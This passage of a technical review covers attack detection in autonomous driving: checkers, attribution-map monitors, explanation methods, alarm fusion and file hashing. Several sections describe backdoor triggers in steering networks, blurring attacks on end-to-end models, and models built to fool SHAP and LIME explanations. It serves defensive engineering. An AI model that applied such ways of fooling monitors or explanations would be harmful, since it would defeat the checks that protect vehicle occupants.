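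The guarantee covers missed obstacles but not false ones, and it holds only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also assumes accurate sensors and up-to-date messages. These conditions are reasonable when the danger is a mistake in a neural network, but an attacker can deliberately break them. If false LiDAR data hide the stopped car, the checker misses it too.

### When the checker shares the error

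Emergency braking is a familiar, simple checker. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much it depends on separate data. They ran a newer version of OpenPilot in a simulator and imitated a printed pattern that makes the car ahead seem farther away. Emergency braking alone prevented every accident when it had an independent source of distance data, but only 19% when it used the same false distance as OpenPilot.

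The system divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and begins to brake when this falls below *v* / 3.8 seconds, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the limit is 2.6 seconds. If a stopped car is 22 metres away, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds and the vehicle should brake. The simulated attack adds 15 metres to the distance at this range, so the system calculates 3.7 seconds and does not brake.

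A check on the object's movement would also detect this version of the attack fairly easily. The attack adds 38 metres once the true distance falls below 20 metres, so the reported distance jumps from 35 to 58 metres. A smoother error might pass this check.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, proved a general version of the result. Suppose the main obstacle detector and the checker both use the output of one earlier component, and that this component and the detector are both faulty. The probability that the error reaches the planner is

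*p* = *f*₁ × *f*₃

where *f*₁ is the probability that an error passes from the detector to the planner, and *f*₃ is the probability that an error passes from the shared component to the checker. If both are 0.5, *p* is 25%. With a checker that works correctly and does not use the shared component, *p* is zero. The formula describes accidental faults. An attacker can choose an error that affects both the detector and the checker, which could bring *p* close to 1.

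An independent measurement of distance also leaves other quantities unchecked. Checking the steering, for example, requires independent evidence of where the lane is. When Chen and colleagues altered the steering instead, emergency braking with independent data prevented only 41% of accidents, mostly by happening to stop the car before it left the lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), an attack on OpenPilot's lane detection caused a real Toyota Camry to hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with its emergency braking on.

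### The cost of independence

An independent path needs at least one separate sensor and preferably a separate computer. It can also make the vehicle stop too often, because a simple checker has less information than the software it supervises. The *Synergistic Simplex* tests measured this by making the main software miss an obstacle in a simulator without other traffic. Each figure is the result of ten runs:

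| Arrangement | Collisions with an obstacle in the lane | Routes completed with a harmless obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 | 10 |
| Independent checker | 0 | 1 |
| Checker with lane information | 0 | 7 |

The independent checker could not determine which lane an obstacle was in, so it usually stopped the vehicle for a harmless obstacle in the next lane. With lane information from the main software, it could release the accelerator in this case instead of braking. The vehicle then completed seven routes, but took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

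Bansal and colleagues argue that this keeps the original guarantee, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's outputs. The argument works for a fault in the obstacle detector alone. But the two functions use the same sensors and, in this test, belonged to the same neural network. An attacker who altered the camera image might hide the stopped car and also shift the lane lines, so the checker placed the car in the next lane. A designer concerned about attacks should treat the shared sensor as a shared input, even though the formal definition does not.

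Another way to reduce this drawback is to tell the planner about the missed obstacle and let it look for a safe route before the checker brakes. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs. The other 10 show that the planner does not always respond in time, so the checker must still be able to stop the vehicle.

### Choosing between conflicting commands

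Once a vehicle has several sources of commands, they can disagree. In Chen and colleagues' tests with false distance and steering data together, a simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and limits on commands reduced this to between 50% and 52%. The researchers attribute the drop to emergency braking, which overrode the driver's steering. Their results make this doubtful, because the driver and command limits without emergency braking prevented only 38%.

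Chen and Shin (2026), in *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue against giving any source permanent priority. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system acting on a faulty sensor competed with the pilots for control, and the Germanwings crash as a warning against always trusting the human. Their system, CADCA, decides between a driver's command and an automated one in three steps:

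1. It checks small, overlapping groups of data. For example, a vehicle's change in position should match its speed, and the measured distance to another car should match the positions that both cars report. If a group is inconsistent, at least one value in it is wrong, and the overlaps help to identify which.
2. It builds several "local views", which are plausible versions of the surroundings with different values treated as false and corrected.
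3. It tests both commands in every view. If both are safe, it follows the driver. If only one carries a risk in any view, it chooses the other. If both do, it chooses the one with the longer time to collision in the most likely view.

Suppose a car ahead reports by radio that it is 60 metres away, but the radar measures 40. This gives two views of the scene, one based on each distance. The driver accelerates while the automated system brakes. If accelerating would be dangerous at 40 metres and braking is safe in both views, CADCA selects braking without establishing which distance is correct.

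Chen and Shin tested CADCA in more than 15,700 simulated cases, each with at least one command that would cause a collision. They counted a success when CADCA blocked a command to prevent a collision. Its headline success rate of 98% is for rear-end collisions, which made up about 42% of the crashes between moving vehicles in the US statistics they used. With a single false value, CADCA had success rates of at least 92.9% in other types of collision and never blocked a safe command.

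CADCA did worse when the attacker falsified another vehicle's entire report consistently. Its success rate stayed above 92% for rear-end and side collisions but fell to between 42% and 64% for unsafe lane changes and intersections, because nothing in the false report showed what the other vehicle was really doing. Chen and Shin do not claim that CADCA works when an attacker falsifies data from several vehicles at once so that the data all agree. CADCA is fast enough, taking only 33 ms on a 2016 laptop with 50 vehicles present.

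CADCA can only select from the commands it receives. A driverless vehicle has no human command, so a fallback planner would have to supply the second command. If both planners relied on the same false object list, they would probably agree, and CADCA would have no safe command to select.

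## Using attribution maps to find and locate anomalies

A monitor can compare the object list with the radar only if the driving system produces an object list. A neural network that turns camera images directly into a steering angle doesn't produce one. A monitor for such a network can use an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it influenced the steering angle. Researchers also call these maps heatmaps, saliency maps or attention maps. Similar methods can score each numerical input, such as a speed or a distance.

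A monitor can use these scores in three ways:

- As the anomaly signal. If a network normally responds to lane lines and suddenly responds to trees, something may be wrong. The main evidence comes from simulations of one lane-keeping network, and the results are mixed.
- To show which input triggered an alarm. A series of studies has tested this, but on messages between vehicles and not on data from inside a driving system.
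- To locate the component where the trouble began. The evidence for this is only indirect, because a high score shows where an anomaly is visible, which may be several components after the place where it started.

### ThirdEye: turning maps into alarms

An early version of the idea appeared in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Its researchers trained a second network to predict the errors of a steering network, and it did this better from attribution maps than from the camera images. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, went further and built a monitor that learns only from normal driving, so it needs no examples of failures. They tested it on Nvidia's DAVE-2, a network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side. ThirdEye works in four steps:

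1. It calculates an attribution map for each image with a method called SmoothGrad. The basic score for a pixel is ∂*f*/∂*x*, the change in the steering angle *f* for a tiny change in the pixel's value *x*. These scores can fluctuate sharply, so SmoothGrad makes 20 copies of the image with random noise, calculates a map for each and averages the maps.
2. It summarizes the map as a single number.
3. It takes the highest number in each window of about one second. (Taking the average instead worked much less well.)
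4. It raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. To set the threshold, ThirdEye fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive values, to the numbers from normal driving, and finds the level that only 5% of normal windows should exceed.

The researchers tried three summaries for the second step: the average score, its change since the last image, and the reconstruction error. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between a map and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal maps. The autoencoder rebuilds unusual maps badly, so their error is higher. In this invented example, each map has only four pixels, and the autoencoder returns 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for both images.

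| | Left lane line | Right lane line | Tree | Sky | Average | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| Next image | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.095 |

The average falls by a quarter, while the reconstruction error becomes 19 times as large. The change over time is −0.10 by the published formula, in which increases and decreases cancel out. It would be zero if influence moved from the lane lines to the trees without changing the total. The researchers describe all their scores as positive, so their program may use the absolute value of each change, which would give 0.35.

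### What ThirdEye predicted

Stocco and colleagues ran more than 70 simulated laps at a constant 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). In some laps, the network drove in rain, snow, fog or darkness after training only in sunshine. In others, the weather was normal but the researchers had deliberately introduced a flaw into the network, for example by training it on wrongly labeled images. The car left the track 349 times, although the paper's introduction gives the number as "more than 350".

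ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of these failures as much as three seconds ahead, when the car was still about 40 metres from leaving the track. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera image itself, predicted 75% equally far ahead. In one run, a flawed network missed a right-hand bend, and ThirdEye's score rose above the threshold a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's score did so only afterwards, when the camera no longer showed a normal road.

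The 98% came with many false alarms. In the best versions of ThirdEye, only about 44% of warnings were correct. If 5% of normal one-second windows exceed the threshold, ThirdEye raises about 180 false alarms an hour, which is too many for it to trigger emergency braking on its own.

These tests covered one lane-keeping network in one simulator and included no attacks. The flawed networks are the closest substitute, since an attacker might also alter a network. But their flaws affected the whole drive, whereas an attacker could alter a network so that it drove normally until a chosen moment.

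### A less favorable repeat

Two of ThirdEye's developers took part in a later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which used the same simulator and type of network. The original study had treated 15 images as one second of driving, although the recordings ran at different frame rates, so the later study calculated the window length separately for each recording. It also tested ensembles, which are groups of networks trained from different random starting points. All the networks in an ensemble process each image, and disagreement between them serves as a warning.

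The F3 score in this table combines the share of failures predicted with the share of warnings that were correct, giving more weight to the former. The last two columns come from the 2024 study and show each monitor at its best threshold.

| Monitor | F3 in 2022 | F3 in 2024 | Failures predicted | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 85 | 66 | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 57 | 75 | 79% | 60% |
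| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | 90 | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | 94 | 94% | 96% |

Modest changes to the test put SelfOracle ahead of ThirdEye, so ThirdEye's original lead is weak evidence that it is better. ThirdEye kept a clear lead on the flawed networks, scoring 84 to SelfOracle's 57, but did worse in extreme weather, scoring 66 to SelfOracle's 92. This is plausible because snow is obvious in the camera image, while a flaw inside the network is not. The ensembles did well on both flawed networks and extreme weather.

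ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. If the comparison is with the ensemble of five, which took 2.5 ms per image, ThirdEye took about 260 ms, too slow to keep up with a 10 Hz camera, which delivers an image every 100 ms. The test used no graphics chip, so ThirdEye could run faster on a vehicle, but SmoothGrad would still have to process 20 copies of every image. A team that can train several networks has little reason to choose ThirdEye as its main alarm.

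### Finding the input behind an alarm

SHAP and LIME are common methods for explaining a model whose inputs are numbers. Suppose a model gives a car on a highway an anomaly score from 0 to 1, based on its speed, its headway (the time gap to the car ahead), and whether it is in the correct lane. The car is in the correct lane, but its speed is 120 miles per hour, when 50 to 90 is normal, and its headway is 0.2 seconds, when 0.3 to 0.95 is normal.

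SHAP calculates what the score would be if the model had only some of the values, with typical values in place of the rest. The scores are invented:

| Values available | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Speed | 0.40 |
| Headway | 0.20 |
| Speed and headway | 0.90 |

Adding the lane lowers each of these scores by 0.05, so the score with all three values is 0.85. Speed raises the score by 0.30 if it comes before headway and by 0.70 if it comes after. SHAP averages the increase over every possible order, so speed gets 0.50. In the same way, headway gets 0.30 and the lane gets −0.05. These three numbers and the starting score of 0.10 add up to 0.85.

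LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the car's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most similar copies the most weight. The formula might show that driving 10 miles per hour slower would lower the score by 0.02, and that 0.1 seconds more headway would lower it by 0.15. The car would still be far too fast at 110 miles per hour, but a headway of 0.3 seconds would be just within the normal range. LIME would then rank headway first, although SHAP ranks speed first. Both rankings can be right, so an engineer needs to know which method produced a ranking before acting on it.

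### XAI-ADS and its successors

In *XAI-ADS*, Nazat, Li and Abdallah (2024) applied explanation methods to models that classify vehicles as normal or anomalous, and used SHAP to select the most informative features. Their work and its successors use two datasets. VeReMi contains simulated messages in which vehicles report their positions and speeds, sometimes falsely. The Sensor dataset has 10,000 samples with ten features, including the three in the example above. A model trained on these data can flag a suspicious vehicle on the network, but it does not inspect the components of a driving system.

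The follow-up *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) combined SHAP and LIME with a third method, DALEX. Nazat and Abdallah applied each method to six types of model and gave a feature three points each time it ranked first, two each time it ranked second and one each time it ranked third. New models trained on the top-ranked features reached an accuracy of up to 82% on each dataset.

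That result is modest, because about two-thirds of the VeReMi samples are normal and a program that labeled every sample normal would be right about 67% of the time. On the Sensor data, another type of model reached 99% with all ten features. Selecting features makes alarms easier to explain, but it can discard information that the detector needs.

The explanation methods also disagreed. For the same model on VeReMi, LIME ranked a vehicle's speed in one direction first, while DALEX ranked its *x*-coordinate first. A map coordinate is an odd sign of an attack, so the model may have learned particular places in the simulation or false positions that the simulated attackers often reported. Neither would help on a different road. Finding such problems before release may be the most practical use of explanations, and they would not need to run on the vehicle.

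### From an input to a component

A monitor needs inputs from many components to locate an anomaly inside a vehicle. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that combines signals from across Apollo's components to predict collisions. With false alarms on 5% of frames, the monitor detected more of the dangerous frames than the best alternative, by 15 percentage points in one scenario and 24 in another. Each prediction took 6.26 ms without a graphics chip.

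An engineer could apply SHAP to a monitor of this kind and add up the values for each component. The five-stage attack, which began with delayed LiDAR scans and ended with weak braking, shows what could go wrong. The times and shares are invented:

| Component | What the monitor detects | First detected | Share of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR computer | A short gap between scans | 0.2 s | 0.05 |
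| Perception | The car is farther away than on the radar | 0.6 s | 0.55 |
| Planner | The trajectory ends too close to the car | 0.7 s | 0.25 |
| Control | The braking is too weak | 0.8 s | 0.15 |

Perception has the largest share of the attribution, but it worked as designed, so an engineer who examined only the object detector would find no fault. The order of events points to the LiDAR computer, as does a System Error Propagation Graph, where the other three anomalies are all downstream of that computer. SHAP values can help engineers decide which signals to examine, but the monitor also has to store when each anomaly began and which components supply which others.

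### Why end-to-end models are harder to monitor

In a conventional driving system, perception outputs quantities with a defined meaning, such as "car, 40 metres ahead", and a monitor can check that distance against the radar. The parts of an end-to-end driving model instead exchange latent features, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. One number might depend on an object's distance, its color and the weather, so a monitor can't compare it with a radar reading. Retraining the model can also change what every number represents, which makes the old baseline useless.

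Several checks still work with an end-to-end model. A monitor can compare the sensors with each other before their data enter the model, and compare the vehicle's motion with the model's commands. A separate obstacle checker can test the planned path. But PercepGuard needs boxes around objects to judge whether they move like pedestrians or cars, and an end-to-end model may not produce these boxes.

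In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They altered the camera images but not the other sensors' data. In one attack, they imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabilizer. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

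| Images blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring every 11th image affects fewer than two images a second, and accurate data from the other sensors did not prevent the violations. The pattern was less regular for the other two attacks, which added colored stripes or small pixel changes that imitate objects. Transfuser scored 100 when moderate stripes affected every fourth image and 22 when they affected every 11th. All the scores come from one 1,130-metre route, apparently with one run per setting, so chance probably explains some of the differences.

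### The AD² detector

The same paper presents a detector for these attacks, also called AD², which uses attention but not attribution maps. An attention layer is part of a neural network that learns how strongly to combine different inputs. AD² takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two consecutive moments and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention layer compares the cameras, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the latest images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

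AD² made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route it had not trained on. It took 0.16 ms per sample on a graphics card and needed no access to the driving model's internal data, so it is easy to add to an existing vehicle.

AD² got its perfect score after training on labeled examples of the same three attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that look for unusual images without learning the attacks. These detected the blur easily but could not reliably separate the other two attacks from normal images. AD² might therefore also miss an attack it was not trained on.

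The test also provides little evidence about false alarms over a long drive, since it included 1,780 normal samples. Even if these were independent, zero false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.17% (3 / 1,780), or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 images a second. The simulated attackers also knew nothing about the detector.

### Whether internal data add anything

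ThirdEye relies on the assumption that a network's internal workings show signs of trouble that are absent from its outputs. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested a related assumption on VAD, an end-to-end planner. They trained two monitors to predict when VAD's planned path would be poor. One used 512 of VAD's latent features, and the other used data available from outside the planner: the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path.

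The table gives each monitor's AUC, where higher is better:

| Problem to predict | Latent features | Outside data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 metres from a human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path crosses the road boundary when the human's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Latent features predicted failures fairly well, but adding them to the outside data did not clearly improve the predictions. The test in the first row is partly circular because the planned path helps define the failure. The second row is a fairer test because the monitor with outside data did not have the map that defined the boundary. The same pattern appeared with LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes.

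These were ordinary errors, not attacks, and latent features are not attribution maps, so the result does not rule out ThirdEye's approach. An attack might leave a trace inside the network while the path still looks normal. But the ThirdEye study compared its monitor only with one that used camera images. Any new monitor of this kind should also outperform a simple one that uses the vehicle's speed and planned path.

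### Hidden triggers in a steering network

An attack is most likely to leave a trace inside the network when the attacker has altered the network itself. A hidden trigger (also called a backdoor or trojan) is a pattern that makes an altered network produce an output the attacker has chosen. Without the pattern, the network behaves normally, so ordinary test drives would not reveal the change.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack intended to make a steering network steer right whatever the road looks like. The trigger covers 64 pixels, or 0.64% of the image, so the camera image is almost unchanged. A monitor that checks whether the vehicle follows the steering command would not detect the attack.

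An attribution map might reveal the trigger, because a tiny patch away from the road would have an unusually strong influence on steering. The monitor could then cover the patch and run the network again. If the steering angle changes from sharp right to straight ahead, the patch caused the turn. Covering part of a lane line could also change the steering, so the monitor should also check that the patch has no obvious connection with driving.

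ThirdEye's average would be a poor way to find such a patch. If the scores of its 64 pixels rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and the others stayed the same, the image's average would rise by only 0.005. A trigger detector would have to detect influence concentrated in one place. A brief search in December 2026 found no published test of such a detector on a steering network, although one may exist. Attackers can use the same maps. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses heatmaps to choose trigger positions.

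### How far to trust an explanation

An attribution map can be unfaithful, meaning that it highlights something other than what determined the output. A systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), calls explanations based on attention layers unreliable. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that the attention maps of the driving network it introduces sometimes failed to show the correct cause of a maneuver.

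Faithful explanations matter less for ThirdEye than for the other uses, because ThirdEye only needs the maps to change before a failure, which they can do even if they explain the steering badly. An engineer who wants to know which input caused an alarm does need a faithful explanation, and can test it by changing the highest-scoring inputs and checking whether the model's decision changes. In *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2024), researchers ran this test on VeReMi data. Changing the five features that LIME ranked highest altered the decision for about 90% of normal samples, but changing SHAP's top five did so for only 80%.

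Attackers can also manipulate explanations. SHAP and LIME both test a model with artificial data, so an attacker can build a model that detects these data and responds to them differently. The same researchers built a model that relied on a vehicle's *x*-coordinate but made SHAP rank a meaningless extra feature as the most important. LIME was also vulnerable. The concealment was imperfect, because the *x*-coordinate often still ranked second or third. An attacker would have to replace the monitor's own model to do this, and comparing the model file with the developer's original should reveal the replacement.

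The computing time is a serious problem only if the monitor must calculate a map for every image. If the map is only used to explain an alarm, a faster check can trigger the immediate response while the monitor saves the relevant data and calculates the map afterwards. LIME was usually faster than SHAP in the 2024 tests, but SHAP gave more consistent rankings when the researchers repeated the calculation.

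The hardest objection to answer is that attribution shows what influenced a model, not what caused an event. If an attacker moves a stopped car into the next lane in the object list, a faithful explanation of the planner's decision will show that the car's position mattered, just as it would if the car really were in the next lane. To find out whether the position is false, the monitor has to replace it with an independent measurement, such as the radar's, and run the planner again. If the new plan stops the autonomous vehicle, the disputed position made the difference, and the monitor can investigate that specific disagreement between perception and radar.

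## Combining alarms, setting thresholds and responding

A monitor that checks messages, timing, sensors, motion and commands will often find several weak signs of an attack but no proof. For example, a LiDAR scan may arrive late, the radar and the object list may differ by a few metres, and the braking may be slightly too weak for the distance measured by the radar. Each of these can happen on an ordinary drive. The monitor therefore needs a rule for combining alarms, a threshold for acting on the result, and a response that does less harm than the attack would.

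### Any alarm, all alarms or a majority

The simplest rule is to report an attack when any check raises an alarm, and the strictest is to report one only when all of them do. Suppose three checks with independent errors each run ten times a second. Each detects 80% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases.

| Rule | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
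| Any of the three | 99.2% | 2.97% | About 1,070 an hour |
| At least two | 89.6% | 0.03% | About 11 an hour |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% | One every 28 hours |

The majority rule looks like the best compromise under the table's assumptions that every check can detect every attack and that false alarms are independent. But only one check can detect an altered brake command, which contradicts the plan and leaves the sensors in agreement, so a rule that requires two alarms would miss it. False alarms can also occur together, because heavy rain can disturb the camera, the LiDAR and the lane detector at the same time.

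A sensible monitor applies different rules to different alarms. If an unknown program publishes brake commands, the monitor should respond on that evidence alone, but it should respond to a late message only if another check supports the alarm.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score gives each alarm a strength and a weight, then adds up the products. A related formula, called noisy-OR, treats each alarm as a separate chance that something is wrong:

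*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

Two alarms with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. The formula's weakness is that minor alarms add up quickly. Ten alarms at 0.1 give 0.65, even if all ten come from a check that goes off at every busy junction.

One way to reduce false alarms is to give less weight to alarms that are common in normal operation. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on company computer networks. Compared with plain noisy-OR, the weighting cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day and detected the same share of attacks. On a vehicle, a timing alarm would get a low weight and an alarm about an unknown publisher a high one. The weights should stay fixed between software releases. Otherwise, an attacker who could trigger a check harmlessly for weeks might cause the monitor to give that check less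 weight.

A neural network can also learn to combine the signals. *EvoEye* uses a separate small network to summarize each component's data at each moment, then merges the summaries and tracks them over time. This could reveal combinations that no engineer has thought of. But *EvoEye* learned to predict safety failures, so an intrusion that has not yet affected the driving would probably not raise its score.

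### Updating a probability

Bayesian updating starts with the odds that something is wrong and adjusts them after each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the alarm if something is wrong / chance of the alarm if nothing is)

An alarm from a check with 80% detection and 1% false alarms has a likelihood ratio of 80. If the odds that the LiDAR data are wrong start at 1 to 10,000, one alarm raises the probability to 0.8% and a second, independent alarm raises it to 39%. When the check raises no alarm, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.99, so the odds fall to about a fifth of their previous value.

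The same calculation can identify the sensor behind an alarm. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) draw a graph that links each sensor to the quantities it helps to estimate. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the cart's position comes from a wheel sensor and a camera, and its speed from the wheel sensor and an inertial sensor. If alarms appear for position and speed together, the wheel sensor is the most likely cause, because only it contributes to both. Their method also allows for alarms that persist over time, so it does not treat ten alarms in a row as ten independent pieces of evidence.

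### Matching alarms to possible attack steps

A score ignores the order of events, although the order can be the best evidence of a multi-stage attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) gives an office example in which a deceptive email leads to a stolen password, access to other computers and data theft. The sequence of alarms shows what the attacker is doing, even though each alarm may be unremarkable by itself.

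To use this on a vehicle, a designer draws a graph of possible attack steps, and the monitor matches each alarm to a step. It then checks whether an earlier alarm could have led to the new one within a plausible time. A chain of linked alarms gets a higher score than the same number of unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues' error graphs could supply the later part of such a graph, with extra nodes for intrusions into the vehicle's computers.

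*SoK: Harmonizing Attack Graphs and Intrusion Detection Systems* (Agiollo, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers that combine alarms with attack graphs on computer networks. In 46 of them, alarms help to build the graph. Others use a finished graph to filter out false alarms, such as those that fit no possible attack. The review identifies two common problems: the number of possible paths grows very quickly with network size, and most methods assume that the network never changes. A vehicle has a fairly fixed set of components, which should keep its graph manageable, but every software update could add or remove a link.

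In the company-network tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a graph method detected 98% of the attacks that crossed at least two layers of the network and 65% of those that stayed in one. It raised 19 false alarms a day, compared with 11 for the weighted score. The researchers then added ten types of attack that they had written after tuning the method. It detected only 30% of these, down from 97% of the earlier types. A graph is therefore most useful against attacks similar to those its designer had in mind.

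An intruder can also mislead the matching. In the login example from Sachenbacher and colleagues, the diagnosis treated the absence of an illegal jump in the software records as evidence against code injection, but the intruder had rewritten those records. A monitor should treat missing evidence from a suspect component as unknown.

### The five-stage attack as a timeline

In the five-stage attack, an intruder in the LiDAR's computer delays the scans by half a second, and the vehicle brakes too weakly for a stopped car. The table shows this attack with invented numbers. The delay begins at time zero, when the stopped car is 40 metres ahead. Each check raises its own alarm at a score of 0.8, and the combined alarm goes off at a total of 1.5. The odds that a fault or an attack has made the LiDAR data wrong start at 1 to 10,000.

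| Time | What the monitor detects | Score | Total | Evidence ratio | Probability that the LiDAR data are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −120 s | An unexpected connection to the LiDAR computer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 s | A gap in the LiDAR scans | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.6 s | The car is 5 metres farther away in the object list than on the radar | 0.7 | 1.6 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.7 s | The trajectory ends where the radar measures the car | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 | 67% |
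| 0.8 s | The braking is too weak for the radar distance | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 75% |

No check reaches 0.8, so both the any-alarm rule and the all-alarm rule miss the attack, but the total passes 1.5 after 0.6 seconds. If the monitor discarded each alarm after ten seconds, the suspicious connection would no longer count toward the total, which would pass 1.5 one step later. At 0.6 seconds the car is still 34 metres away, and the vehicle can stop 5 metres short of it by braking at about 1.7 metres per second squared, without an emergency stop.

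The last two ratios are small because those alarms add little evidence. Once the object list disagrees with the radar, the plan and the braking will too, whether the object list or the radar is wrong. If a designer gave each of these alarms a ratio of 50, the odds would jump to 2,500 to 1 because of a single disagreement, which a faulty radar could also explain.

The starting odds matter just as much. For a deliberate attack they might be 1 to 10 million, and the same ratios would then give a probability of only 0.3%. The evidence can therefore justify distrusting the LiDAR long before it justifies reporting an attack.

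### A coordinator tested on a small vehicle

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) proposes a design that runs from the first alarm to the response. A "cross-layer coordinator" collects anomalies from all parts of the driving software, checks whether the parts are consistent with each other, and reconfigures the system when they are not. The coordinator can switch to verified backup programs, draw on different kinds of sensors and algorithms, and periodically change software settings and communication channels so that an attacker cannot rely on them.

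The researchers tested two parts of the design on the QCar, a small research vehicle made by Quanser. In one experiment, they blinded its depth camera, which measures distance, with a wide laser beam. A controller recorded when the laser was on, so they could label each sample as normal or attacked. They then trained seven types of model on 88,976 samples of the vehicle's behavior. The best, a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote), detected 89.4% of the attacked samples (a recall of 0.894). Its precision was 0.801, so about one alarm in five was false.

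To choose an alarm threshold, the researchers examined the random forest's scores on one part of the data. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 flagged 155 of 3,893 normal samples, a false-positive rate of 3.98%, and missed no attacks. These results are much better than those of the main test:

| | Main test | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal samples | 45,001 | 3,893 |
| Attacked samples | 43,975 | 13,902 |
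| Normal samples flagged | About 22% | 3.98% |
| Attacked samples missed | 10.6% | 0% |

The 22% is calculated from the published precision and recall. The main test divided the data into five balanced parts, or folds, each of which should have held about 9,000 normal samples. The threshold test used a single fold with fewer than half as many, and the paper does not explain the difference. The zero-miss result is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on new data, and the main test is better evidence. Even the main test may overstate performance, because the models trained on labeled examples of the same laser attack. It measured how well they recognize a known attack, although the paper calls the method anomaly detection.

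### File hashes

In the second experiment, Tsai and colleagues altered the files of the QCar's object detector, such as its detection thresholds or the list that links its outputs to class names. To find such changes, the vehicle's computer regularly calculates a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. The computer compares this hash with a trusted one in protected storage. If they differ, it switches to a verified backup detector and restores the original files. The vehicle keeps driving, and the main detector takes over again once the hashes match.

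The checks found all five changes in each condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second. In one run, the computer detected the tampering after 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds. In a separate run, the QCar was moving at about 0.33 metres per second when the researchers altered the files, and it still stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later.

Detection would usually take longer than 0.030 seconds, because the computer calculated the hash only every one, three or five seconds. A change made just after a check would go unnoticed for almost the whole interval. With a five-second interval, a full-size vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second could cover nearly 50 metres with an altered detector, farther than the distance to the stopped car. Hashing every file frequently would overload a vehicle with dozens of programs, so the researchers suggest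 checking only the files that matter for safety, at staggered times or after events such as an update or restart.

Hashing should raise few false alarms as long as each legitimate update also replaces the trusted hash. But it covers only stored files, so it would not detect delayed LiDAR scans, a false message or a program altered in memory. Restoring a file does not remove the intruder, who could change it again. If the detector has already loaded the altered file, it may also need a restart before the restored one takes effect.

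The two separate experiments each tested one detector against one kind of attack. Tsai and colleagues did not test a multi-stage attack, so there is no evidence yet that the coordinator can connect weak alarms from different components.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

Even a false-positive rate of 3.98% produces about 1,430 false alarms an hour at an assumed ten checks a second (36,000 × 0.0398). The 22% rate from the main test would produce about 7,800.

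Requiring three alarms in a row reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.0398³, or about 0.006%, which leaves about two false alarms an hour if the errors are independent. Errors are seldom independent, because whatever causes one in one frame is usually still there in the next. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of being followed by another, there would be about 180 runs of three or more every hour. The rule also makes the detector slower to catch some attacks. With a recall of 0.894 and independent misses, it would flag all of the first three attacked samples only 71% of the time, although a longer attack would give it more chances.

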